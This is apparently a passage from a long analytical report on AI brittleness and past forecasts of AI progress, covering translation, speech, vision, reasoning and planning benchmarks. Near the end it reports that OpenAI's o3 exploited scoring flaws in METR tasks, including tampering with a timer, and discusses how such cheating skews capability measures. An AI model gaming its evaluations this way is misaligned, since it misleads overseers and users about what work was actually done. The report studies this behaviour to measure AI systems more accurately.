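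GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the 2,150 tested facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33% of them without extended reasoning. Such models stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they could recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

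All the facts tested came from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in training data, so models may still lack facts from obscure sources. But a model could reproduce most of the rare facts tested in their original context and not when asked about them in another way. McCarthy's successors would recognise this as brittleness. It also casts doubt on Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, because the extrapolation accounted only for model size.

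### Feldman's argument about the long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why rare cases matter so much. Suppose the data consist of many kinds of item with different frequencies, and knowing the label of one kind doesn't help with another. When a kind turns up once in n training examples, the learner can't tell whether it is moderately rare, and worth remembering, or so rare that it will hardly be seen again. A learner that ignores such examples pays for it:

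error ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[m]

The term opt is the lowest error any method could achieve, and E[m] is the expected number of one-off training examples that the trained model still gets wrong. The cost of each is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a kind. In words, τ₁ is the average true frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once.

Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The most common kind then has about 4,400 examples and the 1,000th about four, while the last has less than a 10% chance of appearing. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which raises its error by about 7 percentage points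 (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47).

Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new cases belong to kinds that never appeared in training, and it can only guess at them. Its average accuracy would look respectable even though it would be useless on all of those kinds.

The argument assumes that learning about one kind of example doesn't help with another. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that networks can combine rare examples they have memorised, which would let them handle some cases that were not in their training data.

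For images, the evidence that networks can combine familiar concepts in new ways is mixed. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP's success with new combinations depends partly on how often the individual concepts appeared in its training data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that networks trained on diverse combinations represent concepts in a way that makes the concepts easier to recombine, but that no existing pretrained network did this perfectly.

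### When one property is missing

Rare facts show the effect of coverage most clearly, because questions about them have the same form as questions about common facts and only the number of relevant documents differs. Coverage doesn't have to come from training. Giving smaller models the right Wikipedia paragraph along with the question dramatically raised their accuracy on rare facts.

A system needs enough evidence about the case it is handling, either in its weights or in its input. AlphaFold 2, for example, needs related sequences as part of its input, so it tends to do worse on proteins without known relatives.

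It is harder to tell what causes the poor results on children's speech and low-resource languages. Recognisers probably do badly on children's speech because recordings are scarce, but children's voices also differ from adults' in pitch and clarity. A language with little text usually also lacks other things, including published translations and people who can check the output.

All four cases lack coverage, so they give little evidence about whether other properties matter, but two other cases suggest that they do. Fold-switching proteins have no single right structure, and AlphaFold often fails even on ones it probably trained on. Answers to news questions can change quickly, and assistants that could search the web still named a dead pope as the current one. More examples of the usual kind would probably fix neither problem. Poor coverage seems to explain more of the remaining failures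 than the lack of any other property, but good coverage can't make up for the lack of another property.

### Is the list drawn up after the fact?

Shared properties are easy to find among only five successes. All five domains also had public tests that ran for years and large companies willing to pay for computing power, and either factor might explain the progress as well as any property in the table.

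Another problem with coverage as an explanation is that it can excuse any failure. If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, someone can always reply that the web contains few pictures of such dogs. The explanation is informative only if someone counts the examples before testing the model, as the studies of facts and images did.

The older lists do have the advantage of predating some of the successes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell published theirs before CLIP, AlphaFold 2 and Whisper existed, and image captions and transcribed speech fit its criteria well. Proteins fit less well because the set of measured structures is small compared with the datasets in the other domains.

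A list like this should also be able to fail. These results would count against it:

- Developers replace a tenth of a recogniser's adult recordings with varied recordings of children, keeping the network and the total hours the same, and the gap between children and adults shrinks by less than half.
- Image models do as well on rare concepts as on common ones, among concepts that people find equally easy to name.
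- A network that returns one structure per protein begins to predict both folds of fold-switching proteins merely because it has trained on more ordinary structures.
- A task with all six properties stays brittle after training on broad data, or a task with neither existing examples nor a cheap check stops being brittle. Someone would have to write down the task's properties before the result is known.

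## Past forecasts for speech, translation and image recognition

People have been predicting the future of translation, speech recognition and computer vision since the 1950s, long before anyone knew which tasks deep learning would suit. The accuracy of those predictions is relevant to how much we should trust predictions about reasoning or robots.

### Translation from the 1954 demonstration to ALPAC

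In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration made the front pages and led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machine translation in important fields might be achieved within five years, perhaps three.

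By 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, thought that high-quality translation by machine alone was unattainable. His argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) starts with a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen."

1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Any competent reader picks the enclosure.
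2. The nearby words don't settle the matter. Readers know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen.
3. A translation machine would therefore need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "utterly chimerical".
4. Stored facts wouldn't be enough anyway. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts, and nobody had a serious scheme for making a machine do so.

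Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could pick the right meaning of certain ambiguous sentences. He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific text, but if they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the output. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) said that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators' work, even on scientific material.

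Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but in the third step of his argument he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply it. Nobody wrote the encyclopedia, but networks that learn to predict ordinary text pick up a good deal of what it would have contained. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) criticises the "overestimation of statistics", but learning from data eventually worked. A correct translation of the pen sentence is now weak evidence against him, since textbooks have repeated the sentence for decades, but the 2025 WMT results on recent text contradict the 1962 claim for many language pairs. Models still make mistakes on sentences that require knowledge of the world, such as the one about two nurses who share a men's sprint record.

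He also foresaw the errors that neural systems now make. He warned that a specialised dictionary could be so reliable that its rare mistake would produce "a meaningful but wrong translation", which the editor would have no chance to catch.

*Language and Machines* (1966), by the US government's advisory committee ALPAC, reached a narrower conclusion. Its main finding was that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". John Pierce of Bell Labs, who chaired the committee, had drafted this finding a year earlier (Pierce 1965). By machine translation he meant useful text produced without human translation or editing. His evidence was that the Georgetown project still needed people to edit its output after eight years.

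That was a fair description of the 1960s, but ALPAC also helped make its own forecast come true, because many projects ended after its report. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give mechanical translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower".

### Pierce and others on speech

Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises a 1969 letter by Pierce about speech recognition. Pierce expected no general-purpose speech recognition for some time and very little from special-purpose systems. He argued that people hear only a small part of what others say and guess the rest. For example, native English speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that fluent non-native speakers cannot. He concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. Bell Labs stopped its speech work for several years.

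He was right about the timing, since general-purpose recognition took decades, but his argument has the same weakness as Bar-Hillel's. Recognisers did need information about which words tend to occur together, but counts of short word sequences supplied enough of it for useful dictation without amounting to a native speaker's intelligence.

By the 1990s some researchers thought that small improvements would be enough for speech recognisers to match people. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, disagreed with two papers that put mach
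 error rates at only ten times those of people, and called for a revolution in thinking. Whether he was right depends on whether deep networks, which at first replaced a single stage of the old recogniser, count as a revolution.

*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) lists several dated forecasts from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's books of 1990 and 1999. He expected people to create most text by continuous speech recognition by 2009, which didn't happen. He also expected translating telephones in the 2000s. Skype offered a preview of spoken translation in late 2014 and Samsung built call translation into its phones in 2024, so he was perhaps 5 to 15 years early, depending on the quality required.

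Forecasters also predicted limits that later systems passed. Deep Speech 2, a 2015 paper on a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, said that a generic system probably had little room to improve on clean read speech without adapting to that kind of recording. Baidu's system had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test, and by 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. Whisper roughly halved Baidu's error rate without training on LibriSpeech, so generic systems had more room to improve than the paper predicted.

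### Summer students, a president and a bird

The best-known forecast about computer vision is partly a legend. In the webcomic xkcd's version, Marvin Minsky asked a couple of undergraduates in the 1960s to make a computer identify objects with a camera, and expected them to finish by the end of the summer. Seymour Papert's plan for MIT's 1966 Summer Vision Project was more modest, but still far too optimistic. About ten students were to build "a significant part of a visual system", starting with balls, bricks and cylinders on plain backgrounds. The final goal was to name objects from a known list.

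Andrej Karpathy was pessimistic about computer vision in October 2012, when he subtitled *The state of Computer Vision and AI* "we are really, really far away" (Karpathy, 2012). His example was a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his toe on a scale while an aide weighed himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to recognise that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, know how a scale works, and work out what the aide doesn't know. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition that same autumn.

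About ten years later, OpenAI published an example of GPT-4 explaining a visual joke about a phone with a monitor cable plugged into it. A single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence, and Karpathy's photograph is now useless as a test because the web is full of explanations of it. The five-legged dogs show that a model can describe a picture well and still miss an obvious detail. Karpathy gave no date for his forecast, so it's hard to say whether a decade counts as "really, really far".

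In an xkcd cartoon from September 2014, a programmer says she needs a few hours to write a check for whether a photograph was taken in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to write one for whether it shows a bird. The photo-sharing site Flickr replied that it already had the technology. Its team had spent about a year training deep networks to recognise more than 1,000 things, including birds. PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) quotes Flickr as saying that the bird check had taken "less than 5 years to build". The cartoon's estimate was reasonable for someone starting from nothing a few years earlier, but out of date when it appeared. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, says the bird check is now "trivially easy".

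### Dates that kept receding

Surveys are better evidence than famous remarks, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and report the bad answers along with the good ones. Roger Moore and his colleagues surveyed people at a leading speech recognition workshop every six years from 1997. Respondents gave a year for each statement or answered "never". These are the median years:

| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
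|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Public proceedings are transcribed automatically | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for over 10 minutes without realising | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | not asked | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
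| Number of respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

Between 1997 and 2003, the predicted dates for the twelve original statements moved later by an average of six years. The typical predicted wait grew from 13 years in 1997 to 19 in 2009, then fell to 10 in 2015 and 9 in 2021. The latest figures are the least reliable because they come from only 21 people.

The predicted dates probably moved later partly because of how the statements were worded. Microsoft included dictation in Windows Vista in 2007, so the statement about PCs was arguably already true in 2009, when the median answer was 2015. Respondents may have been thinking about whether people would use dictation. The statement about accuracy is also ambiguous, because it names no language or type of speech. Microsoft claimed parity on telephone calls in 2016, yet the median answer in 2021 was 2030.

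Many of the specialists also did not expect their own methods to be replaced. In 2003, 41% said that most speech recognisers would never stop using hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of n-gram language models, but by 2021 nobody gave either answer.

Attendees found the 1997 results so negative that they agreed not to publish them, because of the possible effect on funding agencies. The results came out only in 2005, along with those from 2003.

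### What machine-learning researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. Each milestone was put to a random subset of respondents. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories would be able to do it within a year if it chose to.

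| Milestone | Respondents | Median wait | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech with various accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 33 | 7.8 years | 2024 |
| Translate most text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8 years | 2024 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning only from films subtitled in that language | 38 | 10 years | 2026 |
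| See one labelled image of a new object, then recognise it in real scenes as well as a typical person | 32 | 9.4 years | 2025 |

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the survey in early 2023 and judged that machines could transcribe speech as well as people but couldn't yet do the other three tasks. The writer Scott Alexander, who also graded it in *Through a Glass Darkly*, agreed and dated the transcription milestone to 2022. Both also judged that machines could sort images into classes absent from training, a fifth milestone that the median respondent had expected within about four and a half years.

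The verdict on the transcription forecast looks generous. Whisper came close to matching professional transcribers in 2022, but the milestone requires transcription in a noisy environment, and short bursts of noise still ruined transcripts of English conversation in 2026. For accented adult speech in reasonable conditions, the forecast was accurate or slightly late.

The translation forecast has proved more accurate. The question lists Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages. In 2025 the best systems matched or nearly matched professional translations in all three, which is a harder standard than matching a fluent amateur, so the median date of 2024 can't have been wrong by much.

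It isn't clear whether machines have met the one-shot image milestone. The example in the question is a platypus, but the training data of a model trained on the web includes many platypuses, so a fair test needs objects that are new to the model. The subtitle milestone is also hard to judge, because developers have little reason to withhold every other source of data from a system.

### How the forecasts turned out

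| Forecast | Made | What happened | How clearly it can be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert: machine translation in important fields in 3 to 5 years | 1954 | Much too early | Clearly |
| Bar-Hillel: automatic translation will never approach professional quality | 1962 | Wrong for many language pairs by 2025 | Fairly clearly |
| ALPAC: no useful unedited translation in immediate prospect | 1966 | Right for the next few years | Partly, since "immediate" has no date |
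| MIT: a program that names objects, in one summer | 1966 | Took decades | Clearly, for the final goal |
| Pierce: no general speech recognition for some time | 1969 | Right | Fairly clearly |
| Kurzweil: most text created by speech by 2009 | 1990s | Wrong | Clearly |
| Kurzweil: translating telephones in the 2000s | 1990s | About 5 to 15 years early | Depends on the quality required |
| Speech researchers: human accuracy by 2020 | 1997 | True for some adult English, false for children | Poorly |
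| Karpathy: understanding pictures is very far away | 2012 | Large progress in about ten years | Poorly |
| xkcd: five years to recognise a bird | 2014 | Flickr could already do it | Clearly, but it was a joke |
| Deep Speech 2: little room left on clean read speech | 2015 | Best error fell from 5.3% to 1.4% | Clearly |
| Machine-learning researchers: transcription by 2024 | 2016 | About right, or a little late | Depends on the noise |
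| Machine-learning researchers: amateur-level translation by 2024 | 2016 | About right | Fairly clearly |

Forecasts were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, even about the same technology. Kurzweil expected translating telephones too early. The speech researchers predicted in 2003 that they would arrive in 2030, and in 2021 that they would arrive in 2034, though Skype had by then offered something similar for years.

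The remembered forecasts are also a biased sample. People still write about the cartoon and Karpathy's post because the contrast with the present is striking. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), for example, discusses the post twelve years later. People rarely revisit unremarkable forecasts that came true, so we can't use the famous failures to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. We can still examine Bar-Hillel's and Pierce's arguments to see where the reasoning went wrong.

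### Newer surveys and scored forecasts

Levermore scored the 2016 survey with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability pᵢ of each event and its outcome oᵢ (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't):

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Changing all the forecasts to predict progress 1.5 times slower or faster gave worse scores, so the overall pace they predicted was about right.

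Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened. Someone who had given every milestone the same 31% chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21, which is about the same as the researchers' score, without knowing which tasks were easier. Levermore's method also rounded many probabilities down, which may have made the researchers look worse than they were. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers probably had some idea of the order in which the milestones would happen, but he reports only one shuffle.

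The researchers who answered a repeat of the survey in summer 2022 did much worse. They expected human-level transcription in 2027, but OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. They put the image-sorting milestone in 2025, although Alexander dates it to 2021. By his count, nine of the 32 milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came on time or later. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

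Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give about the same number whenever someone asks. If they always gave exactly the same number, the forecast dates would have moved six years later in the six years between the two surveys. The median milestone moved three years later, half that shift. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group's usual number may have been about right only by luck.

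Answers about AI in general are even less stable. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other respondents, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave 122 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers asked some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the 50% date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Surveying more researchers makes the average more precise but doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

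Forecasting sites reward accurate predictions and keep a record of wrong ones. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on one such site, Metaculus, which found that its forecasts did much better than a simple formula based on past frequencies. The advantage was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI. That might mean AI is harder to predict, or only that the site's questions about it are harder. Many of the AI questions concern product releases a few months away, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the site can predict when a machine will plan a journey or tidy a kitchen.

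## Whether reasoning and planning are following the same course

In mathematics, code and formal planning, as in most of the successful domains, a program can check an answer with little computation. But these fields have less ready-made training data. Subtitles and captions existed before researchers wanted them, whereas people seldom write down how they worked something out, and when they do, they tend to leave out the approaches that failed. Developers couldn't collect enough reasoning from the web, so they began to train models on the models' own attempts.

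### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of this method in January 2025 with its model R1. It works roughly as follows:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from ordinary text.
2. They give it a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes several attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
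3. The program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. A formula compares each reward with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the text of attempts with a positive Aᵢ becomes more probable and the text of the others less probable.
6. The cycle repeats with new problems.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

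A model can learn to reason without worked examples. It is right more often when it checks a step or abandons a bad idea, so training that rewards correct answers makes that behaviour more common. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The reward depends only on the result, however, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asks seven open models whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A model can score deceptively well by saying "yes" too often, so the researchers also required an example that satisfies the conditions, which is much harder to guess.

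### Reworded and padded arithmetic

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems, and many models have probably seen its questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also included harder versions with extra steps, such as adding another price band and a discount to a problem about the price of a phone call. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

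| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause added, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause generally didn't help.

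Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The results for new names and numbers only weakly support that. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical test that allows for the 50 versions of a question being related. Only 8 showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, half of those changes were no longer significant. With only 100 original questions, the test could miss small real drops. But Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under a different test that other researchers prefer.

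The irrelevant clauses lowered scores far more, and Długosz and colleagues didn't retest them. There seem to be no published scores on that set for 2026 models. The original study also lacks human scores, which would help because a few of the questions are odd. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might wonder why it mentions the donation. Still, o1-preview, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, was brittle in the ordinary sense in 2024. It handled two extra steps almost perfectly, but its score fell 19 points when questions included an irrelevant clause.

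### Planning problems with disguised names

A formal planning problem lists objects, their starting arrangement, a goal, and the allowed actions, each with its preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld that gives the actions unrelated names. Picking up a block might be called "attack", for example. The problem is otherwise identical, so a conventional planning program solves it exactly as before.

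Language models did worse on planning problems when the names in them were disguised. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones, while o1-preview solved 97.8% and 52.8%. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses a similar disguise, with names that are either vague or deliberately misleading.

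Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four of its tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, without outside help. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own but reached 100% on three of the four tasks within the researchers' planning system.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. For the disguised version, they replaced every name with a random string. A separate program verified every plan. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

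| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it consistently recognised the underlying puzzle in four domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never did in the other four. With the random names, it solved seven fewer problems overall in each group. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

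The model used many more words of reasoning on the disguised problems, so names still help it. Its results were also uneven. On Rovers, a domain about collecting data with vehicles, it solved 16 ordinary problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planner typically takes seconds on one processor, so it is the better tool for anyone who already has a formal description of the problem. It is still brittle, because a person has to write that description correctly first.

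Older models are still brittle. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. The model solved 67.5% with no names changed and 40.0% with all of them changed, and it never declined to answer. This is little evidence about the best current models, because the test used only 40 problems and Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024. The result may still matter a good deal to a company running a cheap model.

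### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported a different kind of failure. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight to ten disks, and giving them the algorithm didn't help.

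The best-supported objection concerns River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested such cases and scored every answer as a failure, including the correct answer that no solution exists.

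The comment also criticises Apple for scoring complete lists of moves. If a model gets each piece of text right with probability p, and never corrects itself, it gets all T pieces right with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 pieces and p = 0.9999, that is 37%. A model could therefore understand the puzzle and still fail to write out the whole solution.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves, so the impossible cases didn't affect their main finding. To address the suggestion that models had memorised the Hanoi algorithm, they also supplied an algorithm for a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no improvement.

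*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both disputed puzzles and partly supports each side. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they didn't have to write the whole solution at once. But they solved River Crossing for more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a large enough boat lets the solver repeat the same few crossings, while the 11-move puzzle is short but takes more care.

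Later models can produce long correct sequences. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, longer than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. If errors were independent and never corrected, even a 50% chance of finishing such a plan would require 99.96% accuracy per step. This rules out a general collapse after a few hundred steps, though it isn't a retest of the Tower of Hanoi, since the plan was for a repetitive elevator problem.

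### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it hasn't seen before. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

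The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

score = min(1, (h / a)²)

Here h is a human reference count of actions and a is the number of actions the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the reference gets 25%, so the total is not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The highest score was first reported as 0.37%, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, later revised it to 0.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An EconoTimes article from 28 October 2026 gives the same two scores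 and no newer ones.

The two setups differ in their harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the lower figure comes from the standard harness.

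OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had raised the problem before Astra came out. Under the official harness at that time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to interpret the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that general settings open to every customer are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

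The games were equally unfamiliar in both harnesses, so Astra's 99.9% in one of them is good evidence that it can work out new rules. In that harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But its score fell by about 36 points when the only change was how its memory was handled. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would do badly too, though with a notebook they would probably do better than Astra did.

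Under the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% with a little reasoning, which suggests that it had not learned to take good notes. Perhaps it writes more in its notes when it can't reason privately. A developer who builds a product on such a model can lose much of its ability because of a setting that seems unrelated to the task.

Tuning is harder to rule out. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, but developers knew the format and could train on similar games. Opus 5 did much worse on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It scored 43.4, about the same as two rivals, and did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This looks like the pattern the critics describe, though the test is small. Astra has no comparable published result.

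### Peak ability and reliability

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old math problem, but the same model scored 7.8% on puzzle games. A model's best result doesn't reliably predict how often it will succeed at easier tasks.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has a measure that separates the two. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve can be written as

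odds of success = (H / t)ᵏ

where t is how long the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon and k says how steeply success falls with length. In METR's first report, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of just under an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the ratio is still instructive. With H = 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, the odds at 15 minutes are 4 to 1, so k is 1. Odds of 99 to 1 would then require tasks of 36 seconds. Nobody should trust the curve that far out, but it shows how a model can look capable of an hour's work and still be unfit to do short tasks unsupervised.

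These figures are uncertain because models sometimes cheat. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timer.

Suppose a model attempts 100 one-hour tasks, succeeding honestly on 50, cheating on 20 and failing 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 50% and the horizon on the curve above is 60 minutes, which may understate what the model could have done honestly. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 140 minutes, but this gives credit for work that no user would want. Leaving out the runs with cheating gives 62.5% and 100 minutes, but the tasks left out may be the hard ones.

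### The case for and against a repeat

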